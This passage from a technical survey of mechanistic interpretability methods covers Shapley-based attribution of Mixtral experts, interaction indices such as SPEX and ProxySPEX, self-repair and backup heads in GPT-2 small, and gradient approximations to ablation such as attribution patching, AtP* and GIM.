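Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, released a general software package for MSA and tried it on artificial networks of very different sizes. The package samples orders as described above. If the score is a vector or image, the package computes each unit's contribution to every entry, such as every pixel of a generated face.

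Their smallest networks classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with up to 200 neurons in a hidden layer. They trained the 200-neuron network with and without regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and used zero ablation to score each neuron's contribution to accuracy. With regularisation, removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while removing the other 160 instead had no effect. Without regularisation, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to 50%, and removing the other 160 instead reduced it slightly. The penalty had apparently made accuracy depend on fewer neurons. In networks with up to about 50 neurons trained without regularisation, the correlation between the size of a neuron's weights and its importance was close to zero.

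Dixit and colleagues then studied Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts language model with tens of billions of parameters. Each of its 32 layers has eight alternative MLP blocks, called experts, for a total of 256, and a small routing network picks two of the eight for each token. The researchers scored the experts on nine tasks in three domains: arithmetic with large numbers, identifying the language of a sentence, and naming capital cities. They used 1,000 orders, which took just under nine days on one GPU even after they reduced the weights to 4-bit precision.

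Each expert in Mixtral contains 14,336 neurons and about 176 million weights, so a high score for an expert leaves its inner workings almost entirely unexplained. Scoring each neuron separately with the same number of orders would take about 14,000 times as many runs, or roughly 350 years on the same GPU.

One expert in the first layer had very large scores on every task. Removing it cut average accuracy by 16% from a baseline of 87.8%, whereas removing the other seven experts in that layer together made no significant difference. In layers 0 to 5, experts that scored highly on one task tended to score highly on all of them. In layers 6 to 31, scores still correlated strongly between tasks in the same domain but much less across domains. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the early experts are general and the later ones specialised. The evidence for the later layers is stronger, because that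 one first-layer expert could by itself produce much of the correlation in the early layers.

To see whether the scores carried over to a harder task, they removed experts according to their arithmetic scores and tested the model on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, where the intact model solved about 65%:

| Experts removed | Effect on GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| The lowest-scoring one | slight increase |
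| The 5 lowest | average decrease of 4% |
| The 70 lowest | decrease of 14% |
| The highest-scoring one | about the same decrease as the 70 lowest |
| The 40 highest | accuracy falls to zero |

The ranking clearly separates essential experts from dispensable ones, but it is weaker evidence about arithmetic in particular. The top of the list probably includes experts that every task depends on, like the one in the first layer, and removing them would make the model fail at mathematics along with everything else. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that the scores show what a unit contributes but not how, and that individual scores cannot show whether two units overlap.

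### Credit for features a prediction does not need

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, test Shapley values against a definition of relevance from logic. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. In their main example, a decision tree with four yes-or-no features predicts 0 for the input (0, 0, 0, 0). The only minimal set consists of features 2, 3 and 4, so feature 1 is irrelevant, but the exact Shapley values rank it above relevant features.

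Conversely, relevant features can have a Shapley value of zero, as *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misleading rankings exist for Boolean functions with any number of variables, but leaves open how common they are.

In a smaller example, a model outputs 1 if x₂ = 1 or x₁ = 0, and the input is (1, 1). Since x₂ = 1 guarantees the output, x₁ is irrelevant. Let v be the model's average output over the unknown features, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Then v(none) = ¾, v(x₁) = ½, and v is 1 once x₂ is known. The Shapley value of x₁ is still ½(½ − ¾) + ½(1 − 1) = −⅛, all of which comes from the case where x₂ is unknown.

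A defender of Shapley values can reply that −⅛ describes the model accurately, since x₁ = 1 lowers the output whenever x₂ = 0. The dummy axiom requires a zero score only for features that have no effect in any context. A backup head in a language model is similar to x₁. The intact model may not depend on it for a given answer, but Shapley values still credit it for cases where the main head is missing. That credit is appropriate for identifying heads that could produce the answer, but misleading if we want to know which ones did.

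### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, using an attribution to infer how a small change in an input would affect the output can be no better than guessing. People often make this inference, for example when they see a positive score for income in a loan decision and conclude that a higher income would have helped.

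The theorem covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness is the efficiency axiom, with the model's average output on the baseline as v(none). Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

A user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model near an input x, for instance that its output rises with income or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution. The sensitivity of the user's test is the probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the first is present, each taken for the least favourable model. For any test based on the attribution, the theorem gives

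specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin achieves ½ for both, which already meets this limit.

The proof relies on models that can behave differently near x and near the baseline. Suppose two models use income alone, and both output 0.6 for an applicant who earns 50,000 and 0.2 at a baseline income of zero. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.4 in both. But at 50,000, the first model's output could still be rising with income, while the second's could be falling after a peak at 40,000. For any behaviour near x and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both.

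The theorem requires the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, which it nearly always does. It also requires a class of models rich enough to contain the constructed examples, and neural networks of reasonable size form such a class. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for every model in the class, so an attribution could still be informative about the networks that training tends to produce.

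Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether an attribution could show in which direction to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. Each pixel was a separate feature in the image tests, so the results don't show how the methods would do with larger regions.

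Despite the theorem, all these methods correctly describe the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient is reliable for a small enough change in the input. One can also query the model directly. The researchers calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect whether a model responds to a small change in any of ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too steeply. Shapley values also still divide the difference in output between the input and the baseline as the axioms require.

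The theorem is about inputs, but the OR and AND gates show a similar gap for internal units. A single ablation shows what the model would do without a particular head.

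## Interactions and backup components

The OR and AND gates differ in what their two units do together. An interaction is what remains of a joint effect after we subtract the effects of the smaller sets inside it. For two units it is

m(AB) = [v(AB) − v(none)] − [v(A) − v(none)] − [v(B) − v(none)].

The interaction between two units is the gain from both together minus the gain from each alone. It is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for OR, where either unit alone produces the full gain, and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for AND, where only both together produce any gain.

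### The Möbius decomposition

The same subtraction works for larger sets. The term for three units is their joint gain minus their three single terms and three pair terms. In general, the term for a set T is

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) v(R),

where the sum runs over every subset R of T, including the empty set and T itself. Adding up the terms of all the subsets of S gives back v(S) exactly. This is the Möbius decomposition of v. It has 2ⁿ terms for n units, one for each value of v, so it loses no information.

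The Shapley value divides each term equally among the units in its set:

φᵢ = Σ m(T) / |T|, summed over every set T that contains unit i.

| Gate | m(A) | m(B) | m(AB) | Shapley value of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − ½ = ½ |
| AND | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 + ½ = ½ |

The pair term distinguishes the gates, but the averaging in the Shapley value hides this difference. A negative pair term means the units are partly redundant, and a positive one means their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

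The signs are harder to interpret for larger sets. An OR gate with three units has a term of +1 for the triple, because its three pair terms subtract too much. With ten units, an OR gate has 1,023 non-zero terms, one for every non-empty set, while an AND gate has one. The sign of a pair term also reverses if we count losses from the full model instead of gains from the empty one. Removing either unit from a two-unit OR gate leaves the output unchanged and removing both lowers it by 1, so the pair term is +1.

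### Interaction indices

The term m(AB) describes a network in which every unit except A and B is missing, and such a network may be too damaged to do anything. The Shapley interaction index instead averages the pair's interaction over many contexts. For a set S of other units, the interaction of units i and j is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S),

and the index averages this over all S, giving each size of S the same total weight.

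*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists formulas for several such indices, which differ in how they treat larger sets. An AND gate with three units has one nonzero Möbius term, which is 1 for the triple. The Shapley interaction index gives each of the three pairs ½. The Shapley–Taylor index, when limited to pairs, gives each pair ⅓, so the scores add up to the gate's output. Faith-Shapley fits scores for all sets up to a chosen size so that together they approximate v as closely as possible.

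The usual algorithms for these indices list every set up to the chosen size. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and over 17 million sets of four. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of such algorithms at about 20 units. The number of possible sets of all sizes grows from about a million for 20 units to about a billion for 30.

### SPEX: finding a few large interactions

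SPEX assumes that a few interactions, each among a few units, account for nearly all of v, and it searches for those without listing the rest. Kang and colleagues designed it for inputs such as words, sentences and image patches, but it needs only a value function.

The method uses a Fourier transform in place of the Möbius decomposition:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T), summed over all sets T.

Each coefficient F(T) is added if S contains an even number of T's units and subtracted if it contains an odd number. The coefficient for the pair is +¼ in the AND gate and −¼ in the OR gate, so it also distinguishes the two gates. Kang and colleagues chose this form because it is less sensitive to noise. A Möbius term for five units adds and subtracts 32 values of v, and their errors accumulate, while a Fourier coefficient is an average over all the sets. Simple formulas convert the coefficients into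 Möbius terms or Shapley values.

A mask is a choice of which units to keep. SPEX works as follows:

1. Run the model on a batch of 256 masks built from a random pattern, and take the Fourier transform of the outputs. This gives 256 sums, each of which combines the coefficients of many different sets. Since few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain just one large coefficient or none.
2. Run the batch again with a fixed group of units flipped in every mask, from kept to removed or the reverse. A coefficient F(T) changes sign if the group contains an odd number of T's units. Repeating this with other groups gives a sequence of signs that identifies T.
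3. Decode the sequence. The groups come from a BCH code, an error-correcting code used in digital communications, so a standard decoder can recover T even if the smaller coefficients have corrupted some of the signs.
4. Do the same for two more batches built from other random patterns, and subtract each recovered coefficient from every sum that includes it. A sum that had two large coefficients may now have only one, which the decoder can recover. Repeat until no more can be decoded.

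For 100 units this takes about 20,000 model runs. Kang and colleagues tested how well different attributions predicted a model's output on new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX's predictions were up to 20% more accurate than those of methods that score each unit separately.

SPEX was also applied to a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini got this wrong 92% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, report that replacing "trolley" with a synonym had little effect, but replacing all four words almost eliminated the errors. This is stronger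 evidence for the interaction than a good fit to random masks would be, because replacing words is a separate intervention and the sentences still make sense.

### ProxySPEX: fitting trees to masked runs

Twenty thousand runs are too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues found a further regularity that reduces the number. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they took the sets with the largest Fourier coefficients and dropped one unit from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. Large interactions therefore tend to build on smaller ones, and ProxySPEX uses a type of model that learns such patterns easily:

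1. Draw random masks, keeping each unit with probability ½, and record the model's output score for each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees that predict the score from the mask. These are a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before. A tree tests one unit at a time, so a branch that tests A and then B can represent their interaction.
3. Compute the trees' Fourier coefficients, which requires no further model runs. Suppose a tree tests unit i, and a set T has the coefficient F₀ in the branch where i is absent and F₁ where it is present. Then T gets (F₀ + F₁)/2 and T ∪ {i} gets (F₀ − F₁)/2. Keep only the largest coefficients; about 200 were enough in their tests.
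4. If it improves the predictions, re-estimate these coefficients by regression on the same runs.

Butler and colleagues report that this method matches SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. However, the trees need smaller interactions to find larger ones, and they did poorly on an artificial function that contained only interactions among five units.

Random masks are also poor at detecting redundancy in large groups. A mask removes all ten units of a ten-way OR gate only once in 1,024 draws on average, so the gate would fail about five times in a sample of 5,000 masks.

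### Interactions among attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. The task was the high-school US history section of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They studied layers 1 to 3, 14 to 16 and 30 to 32 as three separate groups of 96 heads each. The value function was accuracy on 120 questions with the removed heads set to zero. They evaluated it on 5,000 random masks per group, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

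Butler, Kang and colleagues used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep, then measured accuracy on the other 111 questions. They compared this with choosing heads by LASSO, a linear regression that gives each head one coefficient and pushes most of them to zero, and with the best of 5,000 random selections. ProxySPEX gave the most accurate pruned model in all three groups and at every number of heads they tried. They report that some pruning raised accuracy above that of the full model. With 111 questions, one answer changes accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence.

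In the early layers, the heads contributed mostly independently. Interactions mattered more in the deeper layers, and in the last group of layers most of the contribution came from interactions between heads in the same layer. This suggests that one score per head describes the early layers much better than the late ones.

Part of the within-layer interaction may come from the ablation itself. After removing heads from a layer, Butler and colleagues scaled up the combined output of the remaining ones to compensate, doubling it if half the heads were gone. The effect of one head therefore depends on how many others in its layer are missing, even if the heads don't otherwise interact. The same scaling applied at every depth, so it doesn't obviously explain the increase. Butler and colleagues also never ablated heads from two groups together, so the study can't show interactions between distant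 layers.

### Self-repair

Redundancy is easiest to see when a network compensates for a missing part. Ablating one component can lead another to take over its role, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect in 2023. The general term is self-repair. When this happens, ablating one component at a time understates the importance of both.

Wang and colleagues identified eight backup heads in GPT-2 small that can take over from the three name-mover heads that copy "Mary" to the output in the IOI task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this self-repair by zeroing all three name movers, which lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29.

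| Heads removed | Sum of their single-head effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

If we treat the name movers and the backups as two units, removing both reduces the logit difference by 0.72 more than the sum of the reductions from removing each separately. The two units therefore behave partly like an OR gate. About half of the logit difference remains even when all eleven heads are removed, so other components must also push the output toward the correct name.

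Gong and colleagues also calculated how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference through the residual stream:

| Group | Intact model | Without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The eight backup heads contributed 1.11 more than before, and the remaining heads changed by 1.16. Calling only those eight heads "the backups" therefore leaves out about half of the compensation.

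Researchers have proposed several causes of self-repair besides dedicated backups, two of which Rushing and Nanda studied in 2024. The first is layer normalisation. Removing a large contribution can make the residual vector smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. If the divisor falls by 10%, they grow by 11%. The second is anti-erasure. Some components normally cancel part of what an earlier head wrote, and they cancel less when that head is missing. Copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues described in the same year, works similarly. Some heads lower the logit of a word that earlier layers already favour, so they do less if the earlier layers no longer favour it. This could explain why the other 133 heads went from opposing the correct name to supporting it, although Gong and colleagues don't break that change down by head.

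When the layer normalisation divisors were fixed at their values in the intact model, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so rescaling explains only a small part of the increase.

### Conditional co-ablation

To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed. In general, an analyst supplies a primary set P, and every other unit u gets the score

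score(u) = E(removing u after P is gone) − E(removing u from the intact model).

E measures the size of a change in the model's output. If an ablation changes the logit of token t by δₜ, and pₜ is that token's probability in the intact model, then

E = Σ pₜ (δₜ − δ̄)²,

averaged over prompts, where δ̄ is the average of the changes weighted by pₜ. This is zero if every logit changes by the same amount, which would leave the probabilities as they were. The measure covers the whole vocabulary, so the method doesn't need to know the right answer.

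The subtraction removes importance that a unit already had. Before squaring, the change in u's effect equals the sum of all interaction terms that contain u and at least one member of P. With three name movers, each head has seven such terms, and the method obtains their sum without computing them separately. Scoring the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small takes 284 runs per prompt. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the whole procedure took six minutes on one GPU with 48 prompts.

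Gong and colleagues prove that some backups cannot be detected by any score based only on a unit's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. Their example is a network that computes the OR gate as q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if not, and b is the activation of a backup. In the intact model both are 1, so setting b to 0 leaves the output at 1, and the gradient of the output with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. A unit with the same activation but no connection to the output would have the same measurements. Ablating the backup changes the output, from 1 to 0, only after the primary set is gone.

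Real backup heads are not completely dormant, so Gong and colleagues compared how well several scores recovered the eight known ones. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score, intact model | 0.665 |
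| Ablation effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Taking the same difference between two states with the gradient-based score gave an AUC of 0.938, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the states. The ranking with an AUC of 0.941 placed only four of the eight backups among its first eight heads, so it is less precise at the top than one might expect from that AUC.

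The comparison also favours the method somewhat, since Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five backups using only the intact model. They selected heads based on where each one attends, what it copies and how little it contributes directly. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.983 on this list, and single ablation reached 0.444.

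The proof doesn't cover scores that compare units with one another, and one such score did nearly as well. It ranks heads by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers across prompts, and it reached an AUC of 0.93 with nothing removed. It was worse at choosing a set of eight heads to stand in for the backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with eight selected heads, the logit difference was off by 0.99 on average from its value with the known backups removed. The average error was 1.24 with random heads, a modest advantage for the selected heads, and 1.79 with heads chosen by correlation.

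A stronger test was to remove the name movers while fixing the outputs of the eight heads chosen by conditional co-ablation at their values in the intact model, so that these heads couldn't compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. These heads, including the four not on the original list, therefore take part in the repair.

Gong and colleagues tested whether any damage of similar size would expose the same backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in the output. When they used these sets instead of the name movers, the AUC averaged 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

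Evidence from other models is weaker because nobody has a list of their backups. In eight of them, Gong and colleagues removed four heads that help to continue a repeated sequence, along with ten more that their method selected. Predictions of the sequence worsened 6.7 times as much as when the ten extra heads were chosen at random. Choosing the ten with a gradient-based score from the intact model worsened predictions about as much, at 6.9 times. Any method that picks important heads would do well on this test, whether or not those heads are backups.

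The method also depends on the analyst knowing which units to remove first. The primary set can be incomplete, since one of the three name movers was enough for an AUC of 0.94. Including the wrong units does more harm. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers reduced the AUC to 0.74. Trying every set of three heads in GPT-2 small as the primary set would take about 69 million runs per prompt. SPEX and ProxySPEX need no primary set, but they require thousands of runs and measure interactions in models that are missing about half of the units under study.

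## Gradient approximations to ablation

Ablation needs a separate run of the model for every unit, which becomes impractical as models get larger and units get smaller. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron separately at every token position. Gradients can estimate the effect of replacing each one with only three passes through the model in total.

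### Attribution patching

Let M(a) be the output score as a function of one unit's activation a, with the prompt fixed and the later layers free to respond. Replacing a with a′, its value on a corrupted prompt, lowers the score by M(a) − M(a′). A first-order Taylor expansion treats M as a straight line with the slope it has at a:

M(a) − M(a′) ≈ (a − a′) · ∇M(a).

The gradient ∇M(a) holds the slope for each entry of the activation. This estimate is called attribution patching, and Neel Nanda proposed it as a cheap substitute for activation patching. It has four steps:

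1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every unit's activation a.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save every a′.
3. Run a backward pass from the clean prompt's output score. This is the procedure that computes gradients during training, and it gives the gradient for every activation at once.
4. For each unit, multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient.

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter, then patch units in order of their estimated effect. Actually patching a unit will reveal an overestimate, but nobody is likely to check a unit whose effect was underestimated, so they concentrate on the important units that attribution patching misses.

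The method extends to the connections between units. In a transformer, the input hⱼ to a component j is a sum of the outputs of earlier components. Patching the edge from i to j means changing i's term in that sum while every other component still receives i's original output. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced, estimates the effect as

score(i → j) = (aᵢ − aᵢ′) · ∂M/∂hⱼ.

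By the chain rule, the scores of all the edges leaving a unit add up to the unit's attribution-patching score. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds. Patching the edges one by one would have taken 32,491 runs per example.

### Gradients of the OR and AND gates

To take gradients of the two gates, we need them to accept values between 0 and 1. Let a and b be the degrees to which the two units are intact. When a and b are each 0 or 1, a + b − ab matches the OR gate and ab matches the AND gate.

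| Gate | Slope in a | At the clean point (1, 1) | At the empty point (0, 0) | Average along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: a + b − ab | 1 − b | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| AND: ab | b | 1 | 0 | ½ |

At the clean point, attribution patching gives each unit 0 in the OR gate and 1 in the AND gate, the same scores as removing that unit alone. The Taylor estimate is exact here because both functions are linear in a when b is fixed. Ablating one unit at a time misses redundant units, so a more accurate gradient estimate of its effect would miss them too.

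The last column comes from restoring both units together, with a = b = t, and averaging each unit's slope as t goes from 0 to 1. This gives each unit ½ in both gates, which is its Shapley value.

This works for any number of units. If each unit i is kept independently with probability pᵢ, the average value of v(S) is a function F(p₁, …, pₙ), called the multilinear extension of v. For two units, it gives the two formulas in the table. When every probability equals t, the slope of F with respect to pᵢ is unit i's average marginal contribution to a random set that contains each other unit with probability t. A particular set of s other units occurs with probability tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ. Averaging this over t from 0 to 1 gives s!(n − 1 − s)!/n!, the weight in the Shapley formula.

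Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley reached a similar integral in 1974 for games with infinitely many tiny players. If we cut each unit into a thousand slices and restore the slices in a random order, nearly the same fraction of every unit has been restored at any moment, so the path stays close to the diagonal.

### Integrated gradients inside a network

Integrated gradients computes this average along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

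creditᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line.

Here F is the network itself, and the equality with the Shapley value generally fails because a network's output with every activation at half strength differs from its average output with half of the activations missing. The two methods therefore divided the credit differently for the earlier function that returns the smaller of its two inputs.

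One argument for the straight line uses axioms. Completeness, linearity and two other common requirements leave only methods that integrate gradients along a path, or average over several paths. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a blog post on attribution between hidden layers, adds a fifth requirement that only the straight line satisfies. If we rotate the coordinates so that one axis points along the activation vector, that axis should get all the credit.

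Under the fifth requirement, the direction that mattered in a layer for a single prompt is always the direction of that layer's activation vector. Finding directions that the network reuses therefore takes many prompts, a drawback raised in the discussion below the post. Apollo Research also had no principled way to choose the baseline. A layer's mean activation usually differs from the result of feeding the previous layer's mean through the network, so attributions relative to the mean don't add up from layer to layer. One commenter rejected completeness and saw no reason to care about the slope near the baseline.

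Inside a network, we must also choose which activations move along the line. If only one head's activation moves, the integral equals the exact effect of patching that head, and each unit in the OR gate still gets 0. EAP-IG, a widely used extension of EAP, instead moves all the input token vectors from their values on the corrupted prompt to their values on the clean prompt. It averages each edge's gradient over K steps and multiplies the average by the total change in the activation.

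This assumes that the activation changes evenly along the way. Neuron conductance drops the assumption by multiplying each gradient by the change in the activation during that step:

- EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) × (1/K) Σ gₖ
- Conductance: Σ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Here aₖ is the activation after k steps, gₖ is the gradient at that point, and the sums run from k = 0 to K − 1. For example, let the output be y₁² + 0.8y₂, where y₁ = x³ and y₂ = x, and let x go from 0 to 1. Holding y₁ at its starting value would lower the final output by 1, and holding y₂ there would lower it by 0.8. With many small steps, conductance gives these same scores. EAP-IG gives y₁ only ½, because y₁ changes most in the later steps, when its gradient is large. EAP-IG therefore ranks y₂ first.

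Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks units by the size of their patching effects, while integrated gradients sometimes doesn't. Real networks are not sums of separate branches, so the guarantee covers only part of their behaviour. In tests on four models, the edges conductance selected overlapped from one sample of prompts to another at least as much as the edges EAP-IG selected.

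### Saturation and cancellation

Attribution patching can also fail at its actual purpose, estimating the effect of a single ablation. Kramár and colleagues identified two ways it misses important units.

The first is saturation. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the first position's score is 6 higher than the second's. The softmax then gives the first position a weight of 0.998. If a patch makes the two scores equal, the weight falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.498. But the softmax is nearly flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.015.

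This problem is worst for queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products give the attention scores. Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, then uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two additional forward passes.

The second failure is cancellation. Suppose a unit adds 1.0 to the score directly and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as -1.0 instead of -0.8, the two effects cancel and the total estimate is zero. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 1.0. In a 12-layer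 model where the other passes give zero, the score is 1/11, or 0.09. This is below the true effect of 0.2, but it may be high enough for the unit to be checked. The method loses the sign of the effect and adds as many backward passes as the model has layers.

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Even plain attribution patching found the most important units with fewer model runs than the alternatives they tried, such as patching units in blocks or in random subsets. For the attention units of Pythia-12B on a prompt about a city's country, most of the further improvement came from recomputing the softmax. The repeated backward passes raised the scores of a few neurons that plain attribution patching had badly underrated. Of the three neurons they highlighted, two had direct effects more than five times their total effects, as cancellation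 would predict, but the third had no direct effect. The benefit was smaller when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

"AtP\*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" provides a check for units that AtP\* still misses. The check sets aside the top-ranked units, patches random subsets of the rest, and compares the average effect of subsets with and without each unit. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the largest missed effect, assuming that the units' effects roughly add up.

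### Softmax redistribution

Recomputing the softmax gives an accurate estimate for one query or key, but some attention scores matter only jointly. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions that supply the values 1, 1 and 0. Ablating the attention score of either of the first two positions moves all the weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. This is an OR gate within a single head. The gradient for the attention score of position j shows the same thing:

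∂M/∂(scoreⱼ) = sⱼ Σ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ), summed over the other positions k,

where s is a position's weight and g is the slope of the output in that weight. If all the positions with substantial weight supply the same information, their g values are equal and the gradient almost vanishes.

Edin and colleagues found this pattern in every input they examined, an average of 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2 during the backward pass, which halves the differences between attention scores. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, for example, the weight on the third position rises from 0.3% to 3.9%. That position supplies different information, so the gradient for the other two no longer vanishes. In tests on Llama-3.2-1B, the adjusted gradients were closer than ordinary gradients to the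 effect of ablating the two largest scores together.

GIM also holds the layer normalisation divisor constant, which removes the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda identified as a cause of self-repair, and it halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two activations. Suppose a query is 4x, a key is 5x, and x is 3. Their product is 180, and setting x to zero removes all of it. The slope at x = 3 is 120, so attribution patching estimates a loss of 3 × 120 = 360. This is double the true loss because it counts the effect of x through both the query and the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct 180.

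The temperature change is the new idea, but it seems to contribute least. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn while scoring the tokens of yes-or-no questions for Llama-3.2-1B. They measured how much removing the top-scoring tokens worsened the prediction, so higher is better. The measure fell from 0.69 to 0.36 without the constant divisor and to 0.45 without the halving, but only to 0.68 without the higher temperature.

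GIM assumes that a disturbance always affects all the interacting attention scores together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this can be wrong, and that the right estimate depends on whether the question concerns one score or several. This difference explains why GIM did better than the other methods tested on one of the MIB benchmark's measures of whole circuits, but did poorly when Zhang and Wang compared its scores with the effects of patching single heads. In their comparison, GIM was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task.

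### Propagation rules

The halving rule has a precedent in layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods start with the output score and pass it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each operation by a fixed rule. In 2024 Achtibat and colleagues adapted the approach to transformers as AttnLRP. For a product of two activations, AttnLRP gives each factor an equal share, which they justify partly by the Shapley value. In the AND gate ab, the plain gradient gives each unit an attribution of 1, and halving it gives the Shapley value of ½. In the OR gate, the gradient is already zero, so halving doesn't change it.

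Splitting credit equally between the query and the key is crude when a component feeds mostly into the query. An earlier propagation method avoided this problem by treating attention weights as constants, but that gives no credit to whatever determined where a head attends. RelP (2025) keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from propagation rules like these.

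### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang went back to the effect of patching a single unit and calculated the next term in the Taylor expansion. With δ = a′ − a,

M(a) − M(a′) = −δ · ∇M(a) − ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

The first term is the attribution-patching estimate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M, and δᵀHδ measures how fast the slope changes along the line from a to a′. In the query and key example, the second term is −180, which corrects the estimate of 360 to exactly 180.

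The full Hessian is too large to compute, but the correction needs only the vector Hδ, which a second backward pass, through ∇M(a) · δ, computes. The calculation took about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. If the patch is too large for one step to be accurate, the multi-step version divides it into K equal parts and corrects each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

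Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from nonlinearities later in the network rather than at the patched unit. For MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the whole network, d²M/dz², with that of the neuron's activation function, f″(z), where z is the neuron's input. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's and almost uncorrelated with it. Using f″(z) for the correction gave errors above 750%.

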